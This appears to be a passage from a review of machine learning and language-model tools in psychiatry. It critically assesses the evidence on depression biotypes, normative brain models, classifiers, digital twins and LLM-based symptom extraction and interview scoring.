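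The Drysdale study shows how an artefact can arise before clustering begins. According to *Systematic Review of Functional MRI Applications for Psychiatric Disease Subtyping*, the researchers searched scans of 220 patients for combinations of brain connections that correlated as strongly as possible with the patients' symptoms, then clustered the patients on those combinations. A scan yields thousands of connections, so some combination will correlate strongly with symptoms by chance. Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (the senior author was Marquand, now a member of the group) repeated the procedure on other patients in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* (2019). They also got very high correlations and neat clusters, but neither was statistically significant.

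*Distinct Biotypes of Visual Perception in Major Depressive Disorder* (2026) checked for such artefacts in three ways. The researchers simulated data with the same correlations but no clusters, and tested whether the real patients formed tighter groups than the simulated ones. They repeated the comparison after shuffling the patients' labels. They also left out some patients, clustered the rest again and counted how many stayed in the same group. Solutions with two and with three clusters both passed the comparisons with simulated and shuffled data, which suggests that the patients fall into more than one group but leaves the number of subtypes open.

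Hahn, the group's other chair, has asked for this kind of check. In *Significance and stability of deep learning-based identification of subtypes*, Winter and Hahn (2022) criticised a paper that had reported subtypes of major psychiatric disorders without any measure of significance, stability or generalisability. Some studies rely on a weaker check, which is to run a second algorithm on the same data. In *Brain contrastive modeling reveals depression subtypes with distinct treatment response and progression* (2026), other algorithms grouped fewer than 1% of patients differently from k-means. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on the choice of algorithm, but it doesn't show that the subtypes are distinct, because most algorithms made to split the heights above into two groups would also cut near the middle.

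The more useful test is whether subtypes respond differently to treatment. The six depression and anxiety biotypes did, but only 250 of the 801 patients had completed randomised trials, or about 40 per biotype, spread over several treatments.

A research consortium called B-SNIP has a better design because it makes predictions that could prove wrong. According to Carol Tamminga, whose lecture Kas and colleagues summarise, the consortium measured cognition, brain scans and electrical brain activity in people with psychosis at five American sites. No biomarker matched the conventional diagnoses closely enough to be used for diagnosis. The researchers instead clustered patients by biomarker and got three "biotypes". The antipsychotic clozapine raised one kind of electrical activity in all three but brought it to a normal level only in Biotype 1, so they predict that clozapine will relieve psychosis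 only in Biotype 1. They also predict that Biotype 3 will benefit most from early-psychosis programmes and Biotype 1 least, and are now recruiting patients to test this.

### Normative models

A normative model can be used without deciding how many subtypes there are. *Using Extreme Value Statistics to Reconceptualize Psychopathology as Extreme Deviations* compares it to a pediatrician's growth chart, which shows the range of heights at each age so that the doctor can see where one child falls. A normative model does the same for a brain measurement. Three members of the group, Andre Marquand, Thomas Wolfers and Saige Rutherford, have done much of the work on these models in psychiatry.

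To build one, researchers collect scans from a large reference population and fit a model that predicts the measurement from characteristics such as age, sex and scanner. They also record how widely the reference people scatter around the prediction. For a new patient, they calculate a deviation score:

$$z = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{predicted}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Suppose a patient's cortex is 2.40 mm thick in some region, the model predicts 2.60 mm for someone of that age and sex, and the standard deviation is 0.10 mm. The patient's z-score is then (2.40 − 2.60) / 0.10 = −2.0. If the measurement follows a bell curve, about 2.3% of comparable people have a thinner cortex there. Many of those people are healthy, so the score isn't a diagnosis.

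Researchers calculate such a score for every region to map where one person is unusual. These maps differ greatly between patients with schizophrenia. *Neuroimaging in schizophrenia*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Lv and colleagues in which 79% of patients had at least one extreme deviation, but no single region was abnormally low in more than 15–20% of them. Patients with schizophrenia do have a thinner cortex on average than healthy people, so comparing averages had suggested a common pattern that most individual patients lack.

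Almost anyone will have an extreme value somewhere if researchers measure enough brain regions, so the 79% is less striking than it looks. With a cut-off of 2.6 in either direction, just under 1% of healthy people are extreme in any one region, but about 75% would be extreme in at least one of 150 independent regions. Real brain regions vary together, which lowers this share, but researchers still need the same count in healthy people to interpret a count of deviations in patients.

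*Lifespan brain structural variation reveals shared organization across mental health conditions* (Hettwer, Saberi and colleagues, 2026) applied normative models to 10,135 people with one of six conditions, including schizophrenia, autism and depression, and 11,998 reference participants. Marquand and Guido van Wingen, another member of the group, are co-authors. Deviations overlapped substantially across diagnoses and followed patterns that also describe ordinary variation between people. This supports ECNP's view that the diagnoses don't correspond to separate brain disorders. It also means a clinician probably can't tell from a deviation map which of the six conditions a patient has.

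The schizophrenia review also describes a ten-year follow-up of people with a first episode of psychosis, in which deviations shrank as symptoms improved. In another study, deviations at the start predicted symptoms and functioning up to ten years later. If other teams can repeat that result, such predictions would be more useful to a clinic than a label.

A normative model's accuracy depends on its reference population, and a small comparison group can even reverse a result. *Brain morphology normative modelling platform for abnormality and centile estimation* (2025) compared 56 people with bipolar disorder with 26 matched healthy people, and one brain region seemed thicker in the patients. Against a large normative model, the same region in the same patients was thinner, which agrees with earlier large studies. Even a large reference population can mislead if it differs from the patient's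 own. *Population-specific brain charts reveal Chinese-Western differences in neurodevelopmental trajectories* (2025) found that typical brain development differs between Chinese and Western populations, so a patient could appear abnormal on one chart and ordinary on the other. A European tool would need reference data from the countries where hospitals use it.

Some researchers now feed deviation scores into a clustering program. *Identifying neurophenotypes of major depressive disorder through normative model of regional homogeneity* (2026) reports two subtypes of depression found this way. Deviation scores are cleaner input than raw measurements because the model has already removed the effects of age and sex. However, a program set to find two groups will return two even if the patients don't fall into distinct subtypes.

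### Telling depressed people from healthy ones

To build a classifier, researchers give a program labelled scans of people with and without a disorder, and it looks for the pattern that best separates the two groups. Hahn's group ran one of the most thorough tests of this method for depression. *A Systematic Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Biomarkers for Major Depressive Disorder* (Winter, Blanke and colleagues, 2024) covered 1,801 people in Münster and Marburg, 856 of them with current or past depression. The group trained and tested 4 million models using several kinds of brain scan and a genetic risk score.

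Accuracy ranged from 48.1% to 62.0%, when guessing would give about 50%. Combining the different scans didn't help, nor did splitting people by age, sex, treatment or whether they had recovered. The researchers also simulated perfectly reliable data to check whether noisy measurements were masking a signal, but accuracy didn't significantly improve. Earlier studies often reported much better results, which Winter and colleagues, in a preprint of the study, blame on small samples and faulty validation. They note that about a quarter of published studies with predictive models in psychiatry include no validation.

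Two larger studies have appeared since. *Classification of major depressive disorder using vertex-wise brain sulcal depth* (Goya-Maldonado, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues, 2025, with Hahn as a co-author) used detailed maps of the brain's surface from 7,012 people at 31 sites. It reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity and would be 50% for guessing. On sites left out of the training data, a neural network reached 51% and a simpler method 53%. When the training data included people from every site, the neural network reached 58% and the simpler method 55%, probably because the models had learned something about the sites.

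Scans of brain activity have done somewhat better. *Multi‐Site Transfer Classification of Major Depressive Disorder* (Su, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used scans from 3,335 people at 33 sites and reports an average accuracy of 70.14%. That figure uses the length of training that gave the best result at each site, which a hospital couldn't choose without already knowing who was depressed. With a fixed length of training, accuracy was 66.75%, but this still required scans of diagnosed people from the site itself. At sites that had contributed no data, accuracy was 62.09%, which is the figure to expect at a new hospital and is close to the best result in Münster and Marburg.

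Electrical recordings of the brain (EEG) are cheaper than scans and gave a similar result. In *Deep learning using electroencephalogram (EEG) data for diagnosing and predicting SSRI response* (2026), a model correctly classified 67.5% of people it had not been trained on as depressed or healthy. The study had 203 patients and 146 healthy people, so labelling everyone depressed would have been right 58% of the time.

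None of these results would justify a diagnostic test. However, psychiatrists seldom need a scanner to tell a depressed person from a healthy one, and may find help in telling two disorders apart more useful. In another lecture that Kas and colleagues summarise, Nikolaos Koutsouleris reported 76% balanced accuracy in separating depression from schizophrenia. People whose depression had begun early in life looked more like patients with schizophrenia, so some of them may have a different illness from other depressed people.

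### Predicting psychosis, treatment response and relapse

An outcome model needs measurements taken before the outcome and a record of what happened afterwards. To predict psychosis, researchers follow people at "clinical high risk", who have mild or brief psychotic symptoms or certain genetic and environmental risk factors. Up to 35% of them develop full psychosis within ten years. Others recover, and a good prediction could spare them unnecessary treatment.

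Kas and colleagues describe the largest study of this group, the Accelerating Medicines Partnership Schizophrenia. It follows about 2,000 people at high risk and 640 healthy people for two years at 43 sites. The researchers collect brain scans, EEG, blood, saliva, speech, facial expressions and phone data. Few studies collect such a range of data, but this one may still have too few cases. If at most 35% of the high-risk participants develop psychosis within ten years, fewer than 700 will develop it within two, and probably far fewer, while the scans alone provide thousands of possible predictors.

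Some smaller studies look encouraging. Verhees and colleagues cite a model that combined clinical data, cognitive tests, scans and genetic risk to predict psychosis. Researchers also tested it on patients from outside the original study. Koutsouleris's team predicted which patients with depression would develop a high-risk state, with 70% balanced accuracy. Still, Kas and colleagues judge that current models for people at high risk are not precise enough to guide individual care.

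For antidepressants, the most relevant recent result in the review by Verhees and colleagues is a 2025 model that helps to choose between ten drugs. The model, developed with data from 9,042 patients, had an AUC of 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. The Israeli model of treatment-resistant depression described earlier, which used insurance records, had almost the same AUC. Verhees and colleagues call 0.65 promising. A model with this AUC might improve slightly on trial and error if it costs little to use, but most of the uncertainty about which drug will work would remain.

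They also cite a retrospective analysis of 248 patients who had received either psychotherapy or medication. Receiving the treatment the model would have recommended was associated with scores 4.6 points lower on the Hamilton scale, a standard measure of depression. This difference would matter to patients if a trial that used the model to assign treatment also found it. Old records alone can't show whether a trial would, because the researchers developed the model after the outcomes had occurred.

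A model that can predict who will get better can't necessarily predict who will get better because of the drug. Khalsa and colleagues call a biomarker *prognostic* if it predicts the course of an illness and *predictive* if it predicts the response to a particular treatment. Only a predictive biomarker helps with choosing between treatments. According to Verhees and colleagues, about 15% of patients get a significant antidepressant effect beyond placebo from their first treatment. Most people who improve on an antidepressant would therefore have improved on placebo, and a model trained to predict improvement will mostly learn to recognise these people.

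Prediction could also help patients decide whether to have electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors induce a brief seizure under anaesthesia. The treatment can work when drugs have failed, but it can also impair memory. Psychiatrists already know that older patients and those with psychotic symptoms tend to respond better, so a brain scan would be useful only if it improved on predictions based on age and symptoms.

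To predict relapse, researchers need frequent measurements, which phones can supply cheaply. An app records movement, location and phone use, and may also ask a few questions a day. A program turns the recordings into daily figures, such as hours spent at home, and looks for changes that precede an episode. Missing data are a particular problem because people may stop answering questions or leave the phone uncharged just as they are becoming depressed.

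Verhees and colleagues describe a study that followed 183 people with depression for ten months and predicted the severity of their symptoms up to three weeks ahead. The predictions accounted for at least 80% of the variation in scores, a measure known as R². R² can be misleading when a study includes both severely and mildly ill people. If 80% of the variation came from differences between participants' usual scores, a model that ignored the phone data and always predicted each person's usual score would have an R² of 80% without ever predicting a relapse. To judge whether the phone data help, one needs to know how well the model predicts changes within each person.

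The review cites a 12-month study of 29 patients with bipolar disorder as modest evidence that manic episodes can be anticipated. The study examined autocorrelation, which is how closely each reading resembles the one before. In theory, a person close to an episode recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so successive readings become more alike. But the study's title reports only "limited evidence" that autocorrelation signals coming episodes.

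ECNP is nevertheless moving ahead with phone-based measurement. Kas's slides list an agreement to start a project that would validate a digital measure of social functioning for regulators. In the slides, he also discloses that he is a shareholder in Behapp, a company that measures behaviour through phones, and its chief scientific officer. He may therefore know more about the technology than most people, but someone without a stake in it should assess the results.

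### How a digital twin works

A digital twin is a model of one person that takes in new data continuously and lets a clinician try out treatments on it first, whereas the models above make a prediction from whatever data they receive. Verhees and colleagues trace the idea of a digital twin to the Apollo 13 mission in 1970, when engineers on Earth rebuilt part of the damaged spacecraft's equipment to work out a repair.

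*Digital Twin Brain* (2026) distinguishes two ways to build a twin of a brain. One starts from biology and simulates how activity spreads along the brain's wiring. The other ignores the biology and learns how a person's responses depend on what happens to them. A very simple twin of the second kind could consist of a single equation. Let $y_t$ be a patient's symptom score in week $t$, and let $u_t$ be 1 if the patient takes a certain drug that week and 0 if not:

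$$y_{t+1} = a\,y_t + b\,u_t + c$$

The twin would work as follows:

1. *Fitting.* The program starts with average values from earlier patients and adjusts them to this patient's history. Say it arrives at a = 0.8, b = −2 and c = 4.
2. *Simulation.* The patient's score is now 20. Without the drug, the model predicts 0.8 × 20 + 4 = 20, so nothing changes. With the drug, it predicts 18 after one week and 16.4 after two, and the score eventually settles at 10.
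3. *Updating.* The patient takes the drug, and after a week the score is 19 instead of 18. The drug may be weaker for this patient than for most, or it may just have been a bad week. The program therefore changes b only part of the way, to −1.5, and the predicted long-term score on the drug rises from 10 to 12.5.
4. *Comparison.* The program runs the same simulation for other treatments, and the clinician compares the forecasts.

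A serious twin would have many more variables, such as sleep, stress, other drugs and perhaps scans. Each one adds coefficients to estimate from a single patient's history. If that history is short, the twin will mostly repeat the averages from earlier patients, and it should report how uncertain its forecasts are. Verhees and colleagues doubt that the language models they consider for a twin's core can do this, because these models handle their own uncertainty poorly.

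### Why simulating another treatment needs causal assumptions

The value of b in this example came partly from earlier patients, and doctors don't prescribe drugs at random. Suppose 200 patients each received one of two drugs, and doctors mostly gave drug B to the severely ill. The invented figures below show how many recovered.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild depression | 48 of 80 (60%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
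| Severe depression | 4 of 20 (20%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All patients | 52 of 100 (52%) | 37 of 100 (37%) |

Drug B works better for both groups but looks much worse overall. A model without data on how ill the patients were will predict that people on drug B recover less often. This prediction is correct, and it will hold for new patients as long as doctors keep prescribing the same way. But a twin that uses it to compare treatments will recommend drug A to everybody, and fewer people will recover.

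An ordinary model estimates $E[Y \mid X = x, A = a]$, the average outcome among patients with characteristics $x$ who received treatment $a$. A twin must estimate $E[Y^{a} \mid X = x]$, the average outcome if all patients with those characteristics received it. The two are equal only under certain assumptions. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of treatment must be unrelated to how they would have fared on it. Some patients with each set of characteristics must have received each treatment. The treatment's name must also refer to the same thing in the data as in the clinic, which is doubtful for a term like "psychotherapy".

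The first assumption causes the most trouble in psychiatry, because doctors choose treatments partly on impressions they never write down. In the table, a model given each patient's severity could compare equally ill patients. But the Israeli insurance records had no standard measure of severity, and adding a million more patients with the same gap would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

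Randomised trials solve this problem because chance decides who gets which treatment. However, they are expensive and usually too small to show which patients benefit more than others. Detecting a difference in a drug's effect between two halves of a sample takes about four times as many patients as detecting an average effect of the same size. Even then, nobody can check a twin's prediction of how one patient would have done on the other drug, because that patient took only one. Researchers would have to randomise patients to treatment with or without the twin's recommendations and see which group does better.

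### Which twins have been tested on patients

No psychiatric twin in this full sense seems to have gone through such a trial. Verhees and colleagues conclude that psychiatry is "not ready yet" for such twins in technology, infrastructure or regulation. They know of no psychiatric prediction model that researchers have tested prospectively, on patients whose outcomes still lay in the future. They suggest testing a twin first in a simulated hospital, then running it alongside normal care without influencing treatment, before starting a trial. This order is sensible, although a simulated hospital can't reveal anything about patients that its designers didn't know.

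Some existing tools called digital twins are much simpler. *Mapping the future of medicine through digital twins* (2026) lists a chatbot that estimates how severe someone's condition is and gives feedback. Its developers trained and tested it on a research dataset. Another system, MTWIN, combines medical information with data from wearable devices to show patients and clinicians how the patient's mental health is changing. Both could be useful, but as described in the paper, neither simulates alternative treatments. If the planned framework sets standards for digital twins, it should define the term narrowly enough to exclude such tools.

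Other projects have built possible components. DELPHI-2M, a model trained on about 400,000 health records, predicts which illnesses a person will develop and did best for mental disorders, according to Verhees and colleagues. DT-GPT predicted the onset of Alzheimer's disease 1.8% better than established methods, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both models forecast what will happen under usual care.

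Medicine has a working example in diabetes. *From narratives to numbers and back* (2026) describes a trial in which people with type 1 diabetes used their own digital twins to see how changes in their insulin settings would affect their blood sugar. Their blood sugar then stayed in the target range for significantly more of the time. But diabetes is close to an ideal case, because a sensor measures glucose every few minutes, insulin acts within hours, and physiologists understand fairly well how the two are related. Antidepressants take weeks to work, their effects are measured by questionnaire, and no theory explains depression comparably well.

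Alzheimer's researchers use twins for a more modest purpose. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* (2026) describes a model trained on 1,909 people from the placebo groups of 28 trials. It forecasts how each participant in a new trial would do on placebo, and statisticians use the forecasts to reduce random variation in the comparison between the drug and placebo groups. The European Medicines Agency accepted the method in 2022. Sponsors report that trials can enrol 9–15% fewer participants, although a much simpler method that looks up similar past patients achieved about the same reduction. The method works even though its forecasts for individuals are only modestly accurate, and it doesn't require the twin to predict the drug's effect. Psychiatric drug trials could probably adopt it sooner than clinics could adopt a twin that chooses treatments.

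### Will larger and richer data help?

The group's plans assume that better data will lead to better models, and some evidence supports this. In the study by Su and colleagues, accuracy rose with the number of people in the training data. Ye, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more systematically in *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models*. A foundation model first learns general patterns from unlabelled scans, and researchers then adapt it to a specific task with a small labelled dataset, which suits psychiatry because its datasets are small.

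Ye and colleagues trained models of different sizes on between 2,585 and 63,401 recordings of brain activity and tested them on 12 tasks, including recognising autism and ADHD. For the same amount of computing, adding recordings helped with more of the tasks than enlarging the model did, and larger models gained more from extra recordings. The tasks did not include depression or any treatment outcome.

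Khalsa and colleagues point to Alzheimer's disease, where large shared studies led to biomarkers that doctors now use to decide who should receive certain drugs. Researchers in those studies had a definite target, the amyloid plaques in patients' brains. Psychiatric disorders have no such well-defined pathology, as Khalsa and colleagues acknowledge, and a larger dataset will not necessarily reveal one.

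The depression studies are the best evidence against relying on larger samples. Goya-Maldonado and colleagues had nearly four times as many people as Winter and colleagues, and their models' accuracy was close to chance. They also mention an earlier model that was 75% accurate in a small sample but 54% accurate in the much larger UK Biobank. The algorithms don't seem to be the obstacle either. Su and colleagues' method was 87% accurate at telling men from women by brain activity, so it can find a strong signal where there is one. More scans of the same kind, labelled with the same diagnoses, probably won't produce a useful test for depression.

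Richer data are more promising, particularly repeated measurements of the same patients, with a record of which treatment each received, why, and how they did. Scans of brain activity also seem more worth pursuing than scans of brain structure. Data from a few thousand patients in randomised trials may be more useful for choosing between treatments than a million routine records. ECNP's description of the first goal doesn't specify what hospitals should record. The group could settle that in its framework without waiting for new infrastructure, starting with a standard measure of severity before and after every treatment.

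## Language models as tools for clinicians

Hospitals hold a great deal of information about how ill their patients were and what helped them, but most of it is in free text. Large language models (LLMs) can turn this text into structured data or summarise it for a doctor who is short of time. ECNP calls such tools "AI-based knowledge systems", and they are the part of the group's third goal that concerns clinicians.

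### One patient's record, step by step

Suppose a 45-year-old woman arrives on a psychiatric ward on a Friday night. The doctor on duty writes half a page, which includes "suicidal thoughts in spring, none at present" and "stopped lithium in August". The hospital also has twelve years of earlier notes. On Monday another doctor asks an LLM-based system about her suicide risk. The system might work like this:

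1. *Collecting the notes.* A program pulls her notes from the hospital's records. Saha and Edgcomb (2026), in *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, recommend running the model on the hospital's own computers, so that the text never leaves. If Friday's doctor forgot to ask about something, the system may treat the silence as a "no".
2. *Retrieving passages.* Twelve years of notes are a lot of text, and LLMs can overlook facts in the middle of a long input. Another program therefore converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, and selects those closest to the question. Wang and Jiang (2026), in *Large Language Model–Powered Diagnostic Co-Pilot (“CapyEngine”) for Mental Disorders*, use this kind of search on a database of symptoms and disorders from the DSM. A search for "suicide" could miss a note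 from 2019 that says only "took all her tablets".
3. *Prompting.* The system sends the LLM the selected passages with instructions on what to look for. Vague instructions leave it open whether thoughts from last spring count.
4. *Structured output.* The LLM answers in a fixed format. Saha and Edgcomb use a score from −3 (strong evidence against) to 3 (strong evidence for), which lets a hospital choose its own threshold for an alarm. Here the LLM might give a 3 because of the thoughts in spring.
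5. *Automatic checks.* Ordinary software confirms that every field has a permitted value and sends malformed answers to a person. It would catch a score of 7, but not a wrong 3.
6. *The clinician's check.* The doctor compares the answer with the notes and decides what to do. A doctor who opens only the retrieved passages won't find the one from 2019.

Saha and Edgcomb tested their version on invented notes to show that the procedure runs. This test does not establish how accurate such systems are on real notes.

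### Extracting symptoms and diagnoses

Verhees's work on prompts includes a study with Pavol Mikolas, another member of the group. Verhees, Huth and colleagues (2026), in *clickBrick prompt engineering*, asked two LLMs whether admission notes from a psychiatric ward described each of 12 kinds of symptom. They started with a bare question, such as whether the patient shows symptoms of depression, and added one part at a time:

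- a role ("You are an experienced psychiatrist")
- a short definition of the symptom
- examples of sentences with the right answer
- an instruction to think step by step

The researchers also tried a more complex "reflection" prompt and versions with deliberate typing errors. Three raters, including Verhees and Mikolas, had independently judged the same 100 cases, and their majority view counted as correct.

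With the best prompt for each symptom, balanced accuracy ranged from 71% for negative symptoms, such as loss of motivation, to 94% for mania. For the smaller model, Llama-3.1-70B, the best prompts averaged 82.8%, about six points more than the bare question (76.4%). The worst prompts averaged 56.2%, but these often contained typing errors, so the gap between best and worst overstates the benefit of careful prompt design. With GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model trained to reason, the best prompt beat the bare question only for depression.

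Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning did best for seven of the 12 symptoms, but prompts with examples worked better for aggression and self-harm, and the question alone worked best for suicidality. A hospital would therefore have to compare prompts for each symptom, and probably again whenever it changed the model. Accuracy would probably be slightly lower than in the study, because the researchers used the same 100 cases to choose the best prompts and to measure their accuracy.

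The models tended to do worse where the raters disagreed. On whether patients were endangering themselves, the raters' agreement was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Better prompts can't help much in such cases, because nobody knows the right answer.

The researchers also used the extracted symptoms to predict discharge diagnoses for 2,520 admissions, a test that doesn't depend on the three raters. Switching from the worst prompts to the best raised balanced accuracy from 71.9% to 76.2% with Llama and from 74.7% to 76.4% with GPT-OSS.

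Verhees's figure of up to 79% for predicting emergencies and coercive measures, such as seclusion and restraint, probably comes from *Risk Stratification for the Use of Coercive Measures* (2025), a conference abstract from Dresden. Llama 3 models extracted five features from the discharge summaries of 2,320 emergency admissions, 193 of which had involved coercion. A simpler program then used these features to sort the admissions, with a balanced accuracy of 71%. The abstract gives 79% for police involvement, the strongest single predictor, without defining the percentage. It would be odd if this were also balanced accuracy, because one feature alone would then have done better than all five together.

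Even 71% would mean many false alarms. If sensitivity and specificity were both 71%, the program would flag about 754 of the 2,320 admissions, and only 137 of those (18%) would have involved coercion. It is also too early to call this a forecast, because doctors write discharge summaries at the end of a stay, after any restraint has happened. They may describe a patient's aggression in more detail because it led to restraint. A forecast could use only what the staff knew before any restraint.

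In *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave three LLMs only the admission notes of 9,923 inpatients at six Chinese centres, with the admission diagnosis removed, and asked for the most likely diagnosis. GPT-4 matched the discharge diagnosis exactly in 71.7% of cases and was more accurate for older adults than for adolescents. This is a good result for a single plain prompt, but the psychiatrists who wrote the notes had probably already formed an opinion, and their wording may have revealed it. The researchers also excluded 2,896 cases with incomplete records or unclear diagnoses, where a second opinion would have been most useful.

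Neither Sun and colleagues nor the Dresden researchers tested whether the models treat ethnic groups differently. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* cites emerging evidence that demographic details in a case can shift an LLM's diagnosis.

### Drafting documentation

When an LLM rewrites a note, small changes in wording can alter the clinical meaning. In *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues (2026) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite 63 outpatient notes from a German hospital so that patients could understand them. Three psychiatrists then compared each rewritten note with the original.

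The LLM changed one psychiatrist's "No suicidality" to a statement that the patient doesn't express suicidal thoughts, which leaves out intentions and behaviour. Another note recorded that a patient felt she was sleeping but didn't look at the clock. The LLM wrote that she slept but felt that she didn't. It also attributed actions to the wrong family member, misread abbreviations and added emotional detail. The prompt had told it to keep the original wording of assessments where possible, so an instruction alone doesn't prevent such changes.

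The study doesn't establish how common these errors are, and the psychiatrists agreed only moderately on what counted as one. GPT-3.5 was also an old model by the time of the study. Results with GPT-4 look better. *Natural Language Processing Applied to Psychiatric Clinical Notes*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which psychiatrists preferred GPT-4's discharge summaries to those of junior doctors without knowing who had written which. But *Comparative Analysis of Japanese Clinical Note Styles* cites earlier work in which LLM-written summaries were acceptably clear, though they sometimes omitted important details or included made-up ones. To find an omission, a reviewer has to go back to the full record, which takes much of the time the draft was supposed to save.

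### Scoring and conducting interviews

Psychiatrists measure the severity of depression with scales such as the Hamilton scale and the Montgomery–Åsberg scale (MADRS). A trained rater interviews the patient and scores each symptom. Inconsistent scoring between raters can hide a drug's real effect in a trial. In *How Will AI Integrate Into Psychiatry Long-Term?* (Psychiatric Times), Hans Eriksson of the Munich company HMNC Brain Health expects AI to standardise these interviews in trials before it reaches ordinary clinics.

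The largest of the recent scoring studies, *The MADRS Pipeline* (Fodor, Ócsai and colleagues, 2026), comes from Clario, a company that provides services for clinical trials. It used 1,602 recorded trial interviews. One program transcribes the recording, GPT-4.1 sorts the transcript by symptom, and a smaller language model, RoBERTa, scores each of the ten symptoms from 0 to 6. On 251 interviews kept for testing, the total scores correlated at 0.867 with those of expert reviewers and differed from them by an average of three points on a scale from 0 to 60. GPT-4.1 was a slightly less accurate scorer than RoBERTa, with an average error of four points. It was particularly weak on suicidal thoughts, possibly because its safety training makes it cautious about the subject.

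Clario also wanted to find interviews that the human rater had scored inaccurately. When the system compared the rater's scores with those of an expert reviewer, it caught about 24 of 30 faulty interviews. When it used its own scores instead of the reviewer's, it caught about 8 and wrongly flagged 36 of 275 sound interviews. An average error of three points may be tolerable in a study of hundreds of patients, but it is too large for judging a single rater's work.

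High agreement is also easier to reach when the interview follows the scale. If a patient has just answered a question about sleep, the LLM only has to grade the answer. *“Mirror” Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (2025) calls this criterion contamination, and compares interviews about depressive symptoms with broader ones about a person's life. Clario's system may grade answers well without being able to recognise depression in an ordinary consultation.

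A total score can also hide mistakes on individual symptoms. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic*, gave GPT-4o transcripts of interviews with ten acted patients. Its total Hamilton scores agreed almost perfectly with the scripts (0.974, against 0.992 for human experts, where 1 is perfect). But it gave all ten patients a zero for weight loss, although some had lost weight. In 30 scorings, it added up the total wrongly ten times, and five times it gave three points for a symptom with a maximum of two. Ordinary software could do the addition and reject impossible scores, but it couldn't have found the missing weight loss.

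The best comparison with practising clinicians comes from a team led by Emanuel Schwarz, another member of the group. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (2026), Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues used three acted interviews, with a depressed, a manic and a schizophrenic patient. Ten LLMs read the transcripts, and 108 clinicians, mostly early in their careers, watched the videos. The models and the clinicians rated 100 symptoms as present, absent or not assessable, and a panel of experts supplied the correct answers.

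GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro were right 72% of the time and the clinicians 68%. The researchers examined GPT-5.1 further and found no statistically significant difference from the clinicians in any of the three interviews. The clinicians' most common error was rating a symptom as absent or present when the experts considered it not assessable, while GPT-5.1 more often called a symptom not assessable when the experts had ruled it out. GPT-5.1 also gave that answer for 17 of 27 ratings that depend on watching the patient, such as restlessness or a flat expression, which is reasonable because it had only text. Adding symptom definitions to the prompt helped the two best models slightly but made several others worse.

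An LLM can also conduct the interview. In *Generative AI-assisted clinical interviewing of mental health*, Sikström, Boehme and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo chat with 303 people recruited online. The model began with open questions, formed a hypothesis, then went through the diagnostic criteria one by one. For nine disorders, its conclusions agreed with participants' diagnoses about as well as standard questionnaires did, and 57% of participants found it very or extremely empathic. But participants reported their own diagnoses, and knowing them may have influenced how they described themselves, so the study provides little evidence about people who don't yet have a diagnosis.

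### Suggesting treatment

Evidence is thinnest for treatment recommendation, the use that would affect patients most. Shui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language-informed treatment recommendations in psychiatry* that existing recommendation systems perform poorly because the usual clinical data contain too little information about individuals, and that interviews and notes could fill the gap. This is still a proposal, but it is plausible because notes often contain the reasons for a prescription, which digital twins need for causal comparisons. *Artificial Intelligence for Management of Major Depression* describes an LLM-based aid for choosing antidepressants, which was at the design stage in 2025.

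In *Prediction of 12-Week Remission in Patients With Depressive Disorder*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) used LLMs to predict which of 390 patients on a single antidepressant would recover within 12 weeks. A doctor could use such a prediction to plan closer follow-up, but not to judge whether another drug would have worked better.

In an intensive care test reported in *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, specialists reviewed drug plans that GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 had written for eight invented patients. They found a median of between 4.1 and 6.9 errors per plan, depending on the model, and life-threatening recommendations in at least 16% of plans. Because these are older models, the results can't be used to estimate current error rates. Psychiatry needs a similar test with current models, especially for drugs such as lithium, whose effective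 dose is close to a toxic one.

The other results are also dated, since developers have replaced GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o and released successors to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Current models would probably do better on most of these tasks, but a transcript would still lack the patient's facial expressions and any information the doctor forgot to ask for. Llama-3.1 and GPT-OSS are older too, but a hospital can download them and keep the version it tested. If a model runs on a company's servers, the hospital may have to repeat its tests when the company withdraws that version.

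None of these studies let a tool influence the care of real patients and measured what happened to them.

### What agentic tools add

An agentic tool carries out several steps by itself and uses other software along the way. In the simplest designs, the developers fix the steps in advance. *ADAPTS* (Vail, Cicconet and colleagues, 2026), from the New York company Deliberate Solutions, divides the Hamilton depression scale among 15 LLM agents. Each agent searches the whole transcript for evidence of one symptom, scores it and explains the score. A clinician can check one symptom at a time, and no agent has to process an hour's conversation all at once.

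Vail and colleagues tested the system on 204 interviews. After they added experts' rules for difficult cases, such as not counting insomnia with an obvious external cause, its agreement with human ratings reached 0.877, where 1 is perfect. A senior rater rescored the interviews with the largest discrepancies without seeing the earlier scores. The senior rater's totals differed from the system's by 22 points altogether and from the original raters' by 26. A difference this small, based on one expert's scores, doesn't establish that the system is the better rater.

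More advanced agents choose their own steps. Asked to prepare a decision about restarting lithium for the woman in the example, an agent might look up her last blood levels, find that there is no recent kidney test, check her other drugs for interactions and draft a request for the test. A system that only answers questions would have relied on the information it was given. But the agent could open the record of another patient with the same name, or use a kidney result from 2019. If a search failed and returned nothing, it might treat that as evidence that she takes no other drugs. And if it has permission to order tests or change prescriptions, a mistake can affect the patient before anyone has reviewed it.

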